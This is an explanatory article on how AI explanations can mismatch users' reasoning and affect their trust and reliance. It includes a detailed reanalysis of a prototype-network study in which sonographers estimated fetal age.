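# When explanations reduce trust and performance: mismatch between a model's explanation and the way people decide

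## Trust, reliance and what it means for an explanation to mismatch

In AI-assisted decision-making, a model makes a prediction about a case and a person makes the final judgement. For example, a radiologist may see a model's reading beside a scan, or a loan officer may see a predicted risk of default. Many systems also display an explanation, which is information intended to convey why the model made its prediction. The usual premise is that people who can see a model's reasons will trust it more and decide better, but studies of real users give this mixed support. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested a model with sonographers, the clinicians who perform ultrasound scans, and reported in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* that some of them estimated less accurately with explanations than without.

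One proposed cause is explanation mismatch, a difference between the reasoning an explanation shows and the reasoning its user applies to the same task. This is still a hypothesis. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI should reason the way its users do, but they concede that nobody has directly tested whether people understand explanations better when the reasoning is familiar.

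### Forms of explanation

Explanations come in several forms, and a mismatch can look different in each.

- A heatmap is a coloured overlay marking the image regions that most affected a prediction. On a chest X-ray, red over the lower left lung would mean that those pixels weighed most in a prediction of pneumonia.
- Feature weights list the inputs that counted for or against a prediction, and by how much. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a flu prediction in which sneezing and headache count in favour and the absence of fatigue counts against.
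- Similar examples are whole past cases that the model treats as close to the new one. A house-price model might display three comparable houses and what they sold for.
- A prototype-based explanation has the form "this looks like that" and shows the training examples, or parts of them, to which the model matched the case. A fetus is about 30 weeks old, on this account, because a patch of its scan resembles a patch from a known 30-week scan.
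- Written reasons are sentences giving grounds for a prediction or a piece of advice, now often the output of a language model. A chatbot might advise a parent to turn down a promotion because being present matters to the children.

None of these fully describes what the model computed. A heatmap shows which parts of the image the model was sensitive to but not what it detected there, as Nicolson and colleagues point out. Feature weights are often an approximation. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many copies of a case with some words or image patches removed and records the model's prediction on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving the copies nearest the original the most influence. The weights describe how the model behaves around that case and may not hold elsewhere.

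### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

The vocabulary for people's responses comes from older research on autopilots and factory control. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that a system will help one reach one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, which for a model that gives advice means how far a person's decision moves toward that advice. Trust guides reliance without fully determining it, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for a record of what people did. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, note that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, and may express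 high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

People can rely on automation too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called excessive reliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse", which they said was commonly caused by false alarms. They used "abuse" for designers and managers automating a function without regard for its effect on human performance. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits. For advice from a model, the current terms are over-reliance (following advice that was worse than one's own judgement) and under-reliance (ignoring advice that was better).

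Lee and See argue that trust should be calibrated, meaning that it should match what the system can do, so more trust is not always an improvement. They also distinguish three things on which trust can rest: performance (what the automation does), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers built it). An explanation mostly supplies information about process. According to Lee and See, people tend to trust automation when they can understand its algorithms and those algorithms seem capable of meeting their goals in the situation at hand. A user may understand how a model reached its answer but think the method is a bad one. This gives some theoretical reason to expect mismatched explanations to lower trust, though Lee and See were reviewing research on automation and human relationships and did not test explanations of this sort.

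### The assumption that explaining helps

Ribeiro and colleagues made an early and influential case for explanations. In their example, a doctor who can see a model's reasons for predicting flu can check them against what she already knows about the illness, then accept or reject the prediction. Later work often reduces this argument to a chain in which explanations raise trust, trust raises reliance, and reliance on a good model improves decisions.

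Explanations were always supposed to help people check a model, which can lower trust as well as raise it. In one demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a text classifier that separated documents about atheism from documents about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation showed that the classifier used words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. Anyone reading it ought to trust the classifier less. So a fall in trust after an explanation is not by itself a sign of failure, and whoever decides whether to show the explanation needs to know whether the fall was justified.

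Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. The correlation is reliably above zero but corresponds to about 4% of the variation in trust. It also combines different kinds of measures, since 60 of the studies used questionnaires and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. I would treat it as evidence of a weak average tendency and not use it to predict how any particular group of users will respond.

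The later links are less certain. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written reasons made people rely more on a model without making their decisions more accurate, because reliance on its wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on its right ones. But explanations sometimes help. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that explanations from a language model led to higher accuracy on logic problems from the American law school entrance test than explanations by human experts or displays of probability.

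### Measuring reliance

On a task with a numerical answer, researchers can measure reliance by recording one estimate before the person sees the model's advice and another afterwards. The standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance between the first estimate and the model's estimate that the person then covers:

weight of advice = (first estimate − second estimate) ÷ (first estimate − model's estimate)

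Suppose a sonographer first estimates that a 30-week-old fetus is 24 weeks old, sees the model's estimate of 29, and settles on 28. The weight of advice is (24 − 28) ÷ (24 − 29), or 0.8. A value of 0 means that she kept her first estimate, 0.5 that she averaged the two, and 1 that she adopted the model's. A value below 0 means that she moved away from the model's estimate, and a value above 1 that she moved past it. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the model's, and when the two are close, a small change in the final estimate changes it greatly. Nicolson and colleagues excluded cases where the two were less than a week apart because their model gives estimates in two-week intervals, so they counted those first estimates as already agreeing with it.

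*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that someone may finish close to the model without having moved, so checking how near people end up is not enough. A colleague who started at 28 weeks and stayed there would also end one week from the model's 29, with a weight of advice of 0. People normally move only part of the way toward advice, a pattern that *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) traces through a long line of research. In its own forecasting experiment with 69 participants, people who saw recommendations from two AI sources still gave roughly a third of the weight to their initial judgement.

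The weight of advice measures how far a person moved toward the model's estimate, but not whether moving was wise. Nicolson and colleagues judge that with two comparisons. A person relied on the model if their second estimate was closer to the model's estimate than their first was. The model was better if its error was smaller than that of the person's first estimate. Reliance is appropriate when a person relies on a better model or doesn't rely on one that was no better. Relying on a model that was no better is over-reliance, and not relying on a better one is under-reliance. In the worked case, the sonographer's first estimate was off by six weeks and the model's by one, and she moved closer to the model, so her reliance was appropriate.

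A few invented cases show what the rule does and does not capture. The true age is 30 weeks in every row.

| First estimate | Model | Second estimate | Weight of advice | Verdict | Person's error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 29 | 28 | 0.8 | Appropriate reliance | 6, then 2 |
| 24 | 29 | 24 | 0 | Under-reliance | 6, then 6 |
| 24 | 29 | 24.1 | 0.02 | Appropriate reliance | 6, then 5.9 |
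| 29 | 33 | 32 | 0.75 | Over-reliance | 1, then 2 |
| 29 | 32 | 30 | 0.33 | Over-reliance | 1, then 0 |

The third row is awkward because any move toward the model counts as reliance, so a sonographer who shifts by less than a day is classified the same way as one who covers most of the gap. In the last row, the person "over-relied" but arrived at exactly the right answer, because her error and the model's lay on opposite sides of the truth. Nicolson and colleagues say they use their rule to assess whether the behaviour was justified given the model's relative accuracy, not whether the estimate improved. That seems reasonable to measure, but a study should also report the weight of advice and the size of people's errors.

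Yes-or-no decisions need a different scoring method, and researchers have not settled on one, so "appropriate reliance" can refer to different quantities in different studies. Of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten count following correct advice as appropriate reliance and following incorrect advice as over-reliance. Another ten exclude cases where the person and the model were initially both right or both wrong, because agreement in those cases does not show whether the person could tell good advice from bad. The remaining two classify each outcome by whether the model's influence helped or harmed.

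### Four kinds of mismatch

The word mismatch covers several differences that call for different repairs, and it helps to keep them apart.

An explanation may show different evidence from what the user relies on. For example, a doctor may diagnose flu mainly from fever and cough, while the explanation lists sneezing and headache. Keswani and colleagues cite a study in which dermatologists trusted a melanoma model more when its explanations overlapped more with their own. This correlation does not establish that the overlap caused the trust.

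When a model's explanation uses prototypes or similar examples, the mismatch may be in how similarity is judged. The user and the model can rely on the same part of an image and still differ on what it resembles. For example, a model might match a patch of breast feathers to a patch from another photograph, perhaps because of texture or lighting, when a birdwatcher can plainly see that the birds are different. "This looks like that" is then a poor explanation for the birdwatcher, even if it describes the model's calculation correctly.

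An unfamiliar format is a shallower kind of mismatch. Clinicians who work with ultrasound reason with measurements and anatomical landmarks, and none of the participants in Nicolson and colleagues' study reported having used heatmaps to analyse images. The researchers suggest that decoding the display may have taken effort away from the task, but they did not measure mental effort and say they cannot confirm this. People can also misread unfamiliar formats. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews studies in which people inferred more from heatmaps than the heatmaps supported, or took an explanation of one prediction as a description of the whole model. A misread explanation can look like a mismatch even when the model's reasoning is close to the user's. Training or a redesigned display might fix these problems, but neither would change which evidence the model uses.

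Finally, the user and the model may reach the same conclusion for different reasons. A model that adds up weighted factors can agree with a person who applies a rule with thresholds, as many people said they do in interviews that Keswani and colleagues cite. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated reasons from conclusions in an experiment with 121 participants, eight everyday dilemmas and three chatbot advisors. One dilemma was whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare for work. For a participant whose questionnaire showed that she valued caring for others above achievement, one advisor recommended the party because being there shows care, and another because it would strengthen her reputation. Participants picked the advisor with matching reasons 31% of the time and the one with the same advice for other reasons 29% of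 the time, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

The most popular choice, at 40%, was an advisor that argued from the participant's own values for the opposite decision. Participants may have chosen it because they wanted to hear the case for the other option, rather than because its reasons matched theirs. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it had no advisor that differed on both decision and reasons. It measured which advisor participants preferred to ask, and because the questions had no correct answer, it could not measure whether anyone's reliance was appropriate.

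### Mismatched is not the same as false

A mismatched explanation may be entirely true. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out.

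The doctor in the earlier example looks for fever and cough. If the model actually uses sneezing and headache, an explanation listing those two symptoms is faithful but mismatched. An explanation listing fever and cough would match her reasoning and probably seem plausible to her, but it would be false about the model. If the explanation cites a headache that the patient never had, it is wrong about the patient but might still be faithful to a model working from a bad record. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adds that a medically or factually correct explanation can still be unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion by another route. Lim (2026), in *Editable XAI*, likewise lists AI that is incorrect separately from AI that is incongruent with a user's knowledge, and says that either can cause distrust, errors and extra checking.

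*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) observes that a common way to measure plausibility is to compare the evidence a model highlights with the evidence people highlighted. Such a score comes close to measuring how well the explanation matches the way people decide. A designer who improves it without changing the model may make the explanation more agreeable and less true. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, giving the example of a judge who takes a convincing explanation of a reoffending prediction for the model's real reasoning. This risk is strong with written reasons, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes can be fluent and persuasive while missing the computations that influenced the output.

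Users can notice when an explanation doesn't match how they would decide, but they can't tell by looking at it whether it is faithful to the model, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Better decisions don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it, because the nicer-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but they would learn nothing true about the model's reasoning. When a user complains that a heatmap makes no sense, checking its faithfulness requires testing the model itself. One method is to erase the regions that the heatmap marks as most important and see whether the prediction changes, though this relies on the contestable assumption that each region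 contributes independently of the others.

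## A worked case: sonographers estimating fetal age with a prototype model

Nicolson and colleagues gave ten clinicians a model that estimates gestational age, the age of a pregnancy in weeks, from an ultrasound image of the fetal head. They expected explanations to improve accuracy by raising trust and reliance. The clinicians became much more accurate once they saw the model's estimates, but adding explanations made no clear difference on average, and several participants found them confusing or unhelpful. The researchers proposed explanation mismatch to account for this result.

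### How ProtoPNet classifies an image

The model is a version of ProtoPNet, short for "prototypical part network", a design that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. Their main example identifies 200 species of bird from photographs. It works as follows:

1. A convolutional neural network, which scans an image with small learned filters, reduces the photograph to a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds a vector, a list of at least 128 numbers that summarises one patch of the photograph.
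2. The model stores ten prototypes for each species. Each prototype is also a vector, and it is identical to the vector of a real patch from a training photograph, such as the head of a particular woodpecker.
3. The model measures the distance between every patch of the new photograph and every prototype, then converts each distance into a similarity score.
4. For each prototype, it keeps only the score of the best-matching patch, wherever in the photograph that patch lies.
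5. It multiplies these scores by learned weights and adds them up for each species. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

The similarity score in the third step is

similarity = log((d² + 1) ÷ (d² + ε))

where d is the distance between the two vectors and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match (d = 0) scores about 9.2. The score is 2.4 when d² is 0.1, 0.7 when d² is 1, and only 0.1 when d² is 10. Close matches therefore count for a lot and poor ones for almost nothing.

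In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the head of a bird in a new photograph scores 6.499 against the head of a known red-bellied woodpecker, and its wing scores 4.392 against a known wing. With weights of 1, these two matches would add 10.9 points to the total for that species. The explanation is a display of the matched patches side by side, with a heatmap of where each prototype fits best.

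Training determines which patches end up close together. It rewards the network for placing some patch of each photograph near a prototype of the right species and for keeping patches away from prototypes of other species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest real patch from a training photograph of that species, so that there is a picture to show, and readjusts the weights. Nobody tells the network which patches look alike to a person. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of prototype models in medical imaging, warns that prototypes can represent text markers or image edges when these happen to separate the classes. It also notes that a patch's vector may depend on pixels outside the box that marks the patch on screen.

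Chen and colleagues compare this process to the way ornithologists and doctors explain their own classifications, and they support the comparison with examples. Their experiments measured accuracy, which fell by at most 3.5 percentage points compared with the same networks without prototypes. Testing whether people see the resemblances that such a model finds requires experiments with people.

### Adapting the model to fetal age

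ProtoPNet chooses between categories, so Nicolson and colleagues divided fetal ages from 13 to 42 weeks into 13 bins, most about two weeks wide. The model's answer is therefore a range, such as 18–20 weeks.

They also let the bins share prototypes, so one patch could count toward several ages. In the bird model, each prototype belongs to one species, and training penalises the model when patches from other species resemble it. The researchers removed this penalty because fetal heads at 24 and 26 weeks look much alike.

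The last change simplified the explanations. The model started with 65 prototypes, far more than a clinician could look through for each scan. Nicolson and colleagues explain in their supplement that they set every weight below 0.25 to zero, which left 34 prototypes, and displayed the four that contributed most to the predicted age. On average these four made up 78.5% of the score for the predicted bin, compared with 43.1% before pruning. This slightly reduced the model's accuracy, since its error began to rise once the threshold passed 0.20.

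The researchers describe the four prototypes as showing about 80% of the model's reasoning, but that figure covers only the final step, in which the model adds up similarity scores. It leaves out how the network turned each patch into a vector, and those vectors determine which patches count as similar. A sonographer could see that the model had matched two patches but not which feature had produced the match.

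### The three stages

Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar (a doctor training as a specialist) took part online. Seven of the ten performed obstetric scans daily, and four had at least ten years' experience of fetal ultrasound. Each participant worked through the same 65 images three times, at least 24 hours apart.

In stage 1 they saw only the image. They estimated the age, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, marked the regions they had found most useful, and selected the features they had used from a list of options such as the shape of the skull, how far it had hardened into bone, and the appearance of the brain. Stage 2 added the model's estimate. Stage 3 added the explanation, which showed each of the four prototypes in its original training image beside the matching region of the new scan, with heatmaps and boxes on both. The instructions explained how to read this display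 as "this looks like that" but not how to use it.

Stage 2 showed only the model's estimates, and stage 3 showed the same estimates with an explanation, so the difference between the two stages is meant to isolate the effect of the explanation.

Sonographers normally estimate fetal age by taking measurements such as head circumference and comparing them with a growth chart. In this study they had to judge it from the appearance of the image alone, which no one is trained to do, so the participants were skilled clinicians who were new to the task. Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, the doctoral thesis that first described the study, explains that the images were screenshots taken at varying zoom, which made measurements unreliable. He also wanted to evaluate the model for settings where nobody takes measurements.

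### Average results

The table shows the averages for each stage. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference between stages 2 and 3 at least this large if the explanations had no effect.

| Measure | Stage 1: image only | Stage 2: with prediction | Stage 3: with explanation | p, stage 2 against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 | 0.6 |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.77 |
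| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% | 0.3 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1–5) | – | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.45 |
| "I distrust the algorithm" (1–5) | – | 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.084 |
| Confidence in own estimate (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 | 0.014 |
| Seconds per image | – | 17.2 | 19.6 | 0.66 |

Seeing the predictions cut the participants' average error by a third (p = 0.008). This is unsurprising, since the model's error on these images was only 9.4 days. But the participants followed the model less closely than one might expect. Even with explanations, they were about five days less accurate than the model alone, and in stage 3 under-reliance was more than twice as common as over-reliance.

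The explanations lowered the average error by a further 1.4 days, which could easily be chance. Reliance barely changed. Answers to the trust questions shifted toward lower trust by an average of 0.3 points, but no single question changed significantly. "I distrust the algorithm" came closest to significance, but with so many questions, one result near the usual threshold of 0.05 is not strong evidence. Confidence rose significantly, but by only 0.06 points. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that some participants may have felt surer because they were doing the task for the third time.

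The finding that explanations reduced trust and performance is therefore not an average result. It rests on what happened to particular people.

### Ten participants, ten responses

After stage 3, the researchers asked each participant how the explanations had influenced their decisions. Each answer appears below beside the change in that participant's average error from stage 2 to stage 3. A negative number means the participant was more accurate with explanations.

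| Participant | Change in error (days) | Comment, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.1 | Seeing the area used "improved my level of trust and understanding" |
| 1 | −7.1 | Indicated where to look, but was occasionally "completely off" |
| 2 | −5.9 | Would be more confident scanning live and measuring the cerebellum |
| 3 | −2.8 | No real influence; some explanations related to completely different ages |
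| 4 | −1.1 | "Helped in estimation" |
| 5 | −0.2 | Very confusing; heatmaps and boxes often "bore no relationship to the test image" |
| 6 | +0.4 | Not particularly useful; proof of accuracy would be explanation enough |
| 7 | +1.2 | Did not make clear sense, so relied on own skill |
| 8 | +4.4 | "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" |
| 9 | +4.6 | Interesting to see how the AI reached its conclusion |

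Six participants became more accurate and four became less accurate, though the change was small for about half of the ten. Participants 4 and 6 gave an estimate inside the model's range for every image in both stages, so their changes of about a day or less can only reflect where their estimates fell within those ranges.

Participant 8 most clearly shows the harm that the mismatch hypothesis describes. The share of their estimates that fell within the model's range dropped from 97% in stage 2 to 69% in stage 3. They said they lost interest in the model and stopped revealing its predictions. Since the model was much more accurate than an unaided clinician, ignoring it made their estimates less accurate. Participant 0's agreement with the model instead rose from 49% to 98%, and their estimates improved by a week.

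Two of the complaints may stem from the model's design. Different bins share prototypes, so the display can pair a scan with a patch from a fetus of another age, which may be what participant 3 could not understand. The model also keeps the best match wherever it lies in the image, so the scoring does not prevent matches between patches of different bones. This may explain participant 5's complaint that the boxes sometimes covered the back of the skull and sometimes the forehead, when the head in the test image was in a different position.

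### The mismatch hypothesis

Nicolson and colleagues suggest that some participants trusted the model less because its explanations did not match their own method of estimating age by eye. Elsewhere in the article, they describe a different mismatch, between the measurements and anatomical landmarks that clinicians normally use and the visual similarity on which the model depends. Participants could not take measurements in the study, and in stage 1 they also judged skulls and brains by appearance. A sonographer might therefore find the task unlike her usual work and still judge appearance in much the same way as the model, or judge it quite differently.

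In his thesis abstract, Nicolson presents it as a finding that explanations "can reduce trust (and performance)" when they do not match users' internal decision-making. The 2025 article also weakens this claim to a hypothesis, which is closer to what the data support.

The best evidence for the hypothesis is in the supplement, where Nicolson and colleagues separate the four participants who found the explanations helpful from the six who did not. The two groups' average ratings moved in opposite directions between stages 2 and 3.

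| Statement (1–5) | Found explanations helpful (4) | Did not (6) |
|---|---|---|
| "I trust the algorithm" | 3.00, then 3.25 | 3.50, then 2.83 |
| "I distrust the algorithm" | 3.00, then 2.75 | 2.17, then 3.33 |
| "I felt the algorithm's estimates were accurate" | 3.25, then 3.50 | 4.17, then 2.83 |

The small average drop in trust came entirely from the people who did not find the explanations helpful. They also came to rate the model's estimates as less accurate, although the estimates had not changed. The poor explanations may have made them doubt good predictions.

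This comparison between the groups calls for caution. The researchers formed the groups from answers given after stage 3, in the same questionnaire as the second set of ratings, so a participant who disliked that session might have rated everything lower. The six also began with more favourable opinions, so their ratings had more room to fall. And an explanation can be unhelpful without being mismatched, as participant 6's comment illustrates.

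One change in attitude does not fit the hypothesis. Participants became less comfortable with using machine learning to estimate gestational age in their own practice, and their rating fell from 4.3 to 3.5 (p = 0.046). The fall was larger among the four who found the explanations helpful (4.50 to 3.00) than among the other six (4.17 to 3.83). According to the article, the earlier rating was taken at the start of the study, but the supplement places it after stage 2, so it is unclear whether anything besides the explanations came between the two ratings.

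### Do the individual results support it?

If mismatch caused the losses in accuracy, the participants who got worse should be the ones whose comments describe a mismatch, but the results fit this pattern only loosely. Participants 7 and 8 fit it, since both were put off by the explanations and became less accurate. But participant 9, who got worse by the largest amount, made no criticisms, and participant 5, who described a mismatch in the most detail, hardly changed. Participant 2, the only one to mention wanting a measurement, improved by almost six days, and participant 3 improved despite not understanding some of the explanations.

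Nicolson and colleagues found that participants who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more (r = −0.74, p = 0.014, where r runs from −1 to 1 and a negative value links higher ratings to falling error). They take this as a sign that participants knew whether the explanations were helping them. But this was one of 47 factors they compared with the change in error. Only three had a p-value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce two or three. Two of the three have identical results, which suggests that participants gave the same or nearly the same answers to both questions. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" after stage 3 had almost no relationship with the change in error (r = −0.04), so the participants who ended the study with less trust in the model were not, on the whole, the ones who had become less accurate.

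The researchers compared stages 2 and 3 with an independent t-test, which treats the two sets of results as if they came from different people. The same ten people took part in both stages, so a paired analysis of each person's change is more suitable. The ten changes in the table have a mean of −1.36 days and a standard deviation of 4.32 days, giving a standard error of 1.37 days. The 95% confidence interval is about −4.5 to +1.7 days, with a p-value of about 0.35.

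The data are therefore compatible with a modest average benefit, no effect, or a small average harm. They do not support the idea that explanations made this group less accurate overall. With ten participants, the interval was bound to be wide, and a larger study might find a real benefit or harm within it.

The interval also doesn't account for the order of the stages. Everyone saw the explanations last, on their third pass through the same images, so practice or boredom could have made the explanations look more or less useful than they were. If half the participants had seen the explanations before the plain predictions, the researchers could have separated these effects from the effect of the explanations.

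### How much would people have varied anyway?

People's performance varies from one session to the next, so the range from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse may not be strong evidence that explanations help some people and harm others. The study has no direct measure of this variation because no participant repeated a stage under the same conditions.

In stage 1, the size of the error varied between individual estimates with a standard deviation of 19.8 days. If errors in stages 2 and 3 varied by the same amount and were unrelated to each other, chance alone would make a person's average error over 65 images shift between those stages with a standard deviation of roughly 3.5 days (19.8 × √2 ÷ √65). The observed standard deviation was 4.3 days. The calculation probably overstates the variation due to chance, because participants saw the same images and predictions in both stages, so their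 errors were probably related. Some of the observed spread is therefore likely to be real.

However, something other than the explanations could cause real differences between sessions. A participant might decide to follow the model more closely in one session, or might guess slightly older ages throughout it.

Room for improvement probably mattered too. The standard deviation of the participants' average errors shrank from 6.6 days in stage 2 to 4.2 in stage 3. Combined with the spread of the individual changes, this implies a correlation of about −0.8 between a person's error in stage 2 and the change in their error in stage 3, so the people who did badly with predictions alone improved most. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the stage 2 error enters into both quantities. Even so, room for improvement is a simpler explanation for some of the differences. Participants 0 and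 1 had mostly disagreed with the model in stage 2, so moving toward it could improve their estimates a lot. Participant 8 was already following an accurate model almost all the time, so an explanation could do little to improve their estimates but could make them much worse.

None of this rules out mismatch. The study did not measure it, so we can't tell whether the people with the greatest mismatch lost the most trust. The researchers had some of the data for such a test, because in stage 1 participants had marked the regions they found useful. Nicolson and colleagues don't report comparing those regions with the heatmaps to see whether people with less overlap trusted the model less afterwards.

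The explanations may also have been poor for other reasons. The format was new to the participants and may have confused them, and the displays may not have been fully faithful to the model. By Le and colleagues' count, only four of the studies they examined closely tested whether prototype explanations are faithful, and the fetal-age study is not one of them. If the boxes did not mark the regions that drove the similarity scores, sonographers who said the boxes bore no relationship to the scan may have been noticing a defect in the display rather than a difference between the model's reasoning and their own.

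### The pilot and other studies of prototypes

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had tried the design on a single clinician in 2022. Their poster, *Clinically Validating Explanations for Fetal Brain Ultrasound*, reports that the clinician's average error over 64 images fell from 23.3 days to 9.2 with predictions, and by a further 0.8 days with explanations. As in the main study, nearly all of the improvement came from the predictions. The pilot used the unpruned model, so the displayed prototypes accounted for only 43% of the score. The clinician improved far more than the average participant in the main study, but one person's results reveal little about a group. In the poster, the researchers planned to recruit 30 sonographers, three times as many as eventually took part.

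There are few studies to compare it with. Le and colleagues reviewed research on prototypes in medical imaging up to November 2026, finding 486 studies and examining 101 in detail. In 26 of those, the model explains its predictions by showing parts of images or whole cases. Only two of the 26 tested the explanations on people. One tested them on a medical student and a non-expert. The other was the study of sonographers, which Le and colleagues call the only reader study with clinicians (in a reader study, people interpret a set of images under controlled conditions). For the two most common tasks, classification and segmentation, they examined only studies that introduced a new method, so they could have missed a reader study of a more routine classifier.

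Their survey also leaves out signals such as EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity), for which a comparable experiment exists. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) built a prototype model that sorts recordings from intensive care into six types, including seizures. Eight medical professionals, none of them EEG experts, classified the same 100 recordings with and without the model's help, two weeks apart. Half were assigned to have the help first, whereas the sonographer study used the same order for everyone.

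Average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and all eight people improved. But they saw the model's predictions only alongside a similar example, so the whole gain could have come from the predictions, as most of it did for the sonographers.

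## Finding out how the users already decide

To judge whether an explanation matches its users' reasoning, a designer needs a description of that reasoning. The designer should get this description before anyone chooses a form of explanation, because people who have seen a heatmap or a list of weights may start to think in those terms.

### Methods and what they miss

A good starting point is thinking aloud, in which people say what they are thinking as they work on a case. It captures the cues they consider in their own words and roughly in order, including ideas they later drop. It misses whatever happens too fast to put into words, such as recognising a condition at a glance. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, used the method with 26 people working with an AI's help. They warn that having to talk may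 make people engage with explanations more than they otherwise would. To save time, they collected participants' thoughts only once the AI's output was on the screen. That suited their question, but a designer who wants to know how people decide unaided should record users' thoughts before they see any AI output.

Having users mark the useful regions of an image is quicker, and a designer can lay the marks directly over a model's heatmap. But the marks, like the heatmap, show only where the evidence was. Two physicians may circle the same patch of skin, one because of its colour and the other because of its edge.

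A list of features to choose from fills that gap and produces counts that are easy to compare across people. But the person who writes the list chooses the terms, and people may tick the features they think they ought to use. Any list based on the model's inputs will also leave out some of the cues people use. When Chen, Liao and colleagues asked people to guess incomes, some participants combined age, education and occupation into a "career stage", which was not in the data. Nicolson and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a free-text option to their list.

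Eye tracking records where people look, in what order and for how long, so it can pick up cues that nobody mentions. The recordings are hard to interpret, because a long look may mean that a region is important, hard to read or merely odd, and an experienced person may need only a glance at the feature that decides the case.

Written protocols and guidelines are the easiest source to consult. They list the official cues in vocabulary that users already share. For example, physicians learn to check a mole for asymmetry, an irregular border, several colours and a large diameter. But protocols leave out the judgement needed to apply them. Two sonographers can measure the same fetal structure and get different results. *Whole-examination AI estimation of fetal biometrics from 20-week ultrasound scans* (2024) cites earlier work that attributes 50–80% of this variation to where sonographers place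 the calipers (the on-screen markers at each end of a measurement) and the rest to which image they choose. An explanation that cites "head circumference" would match the protocol but leave out most of what sonographers disagree about.

### How far to believe people's accounts

Most of these methods depend on people knowing how they decide. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of this and that the reasons they give are mostly guesses after the fact. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* and found that people describe how they decide more accurately than it implies.

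Their participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or pairs of films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes and 0.57 in one with films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Other people who studied a participant's choices, and earned a bonus for accuracy, identified the weights less accurately than the participant did. So participants probably knew something about their own reasoning that they could not have inferred from their choices alone.

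They were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Only 35–47% correctly identified their whole method, such as weighing every attribute or using only one, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about self-insight did not predict who would be accurate.

Designers can therefore put some trust in users' reports of which cues matter, but should be more careful with reports of how users combine them. Even that may be too much trust for a clinical task, because Morris and colleagues studied preferences with every attribute spelled out in words, whereas someone reading a scan has to find the cues herself. It is safer to change a reported cue and see whether the person's judgement changes.

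### Whose reasoning should the explanation match?

Users of the same tool may reason quite differently. The sonographers chose about three features per image, and their choices varied widely. An average of such answers may not describe any of the users. For example, if half of a group judges moles by their edges and the other half by their colours, an explanation that gives equal weight to both may suit neither half.

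Nicolson and colleagues argue that varied responses may mean the explanation suits clinicians poorly in general, and not necessarily that every user needs a personal one. They suggest looking for formats that most clinicians respond to in the same way, for example by linking explanations to diagnostic guidelines. This is attractive where clinicians share a standard method, but the sonographers, who judged age by eye, did not share one.

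Explanations could also be matched to the reasoning of whoever performs best without the AI. A cue that many users rely on can be a bad one, and comparing the cues used by accurate and inaccurate users helps to reveal this.

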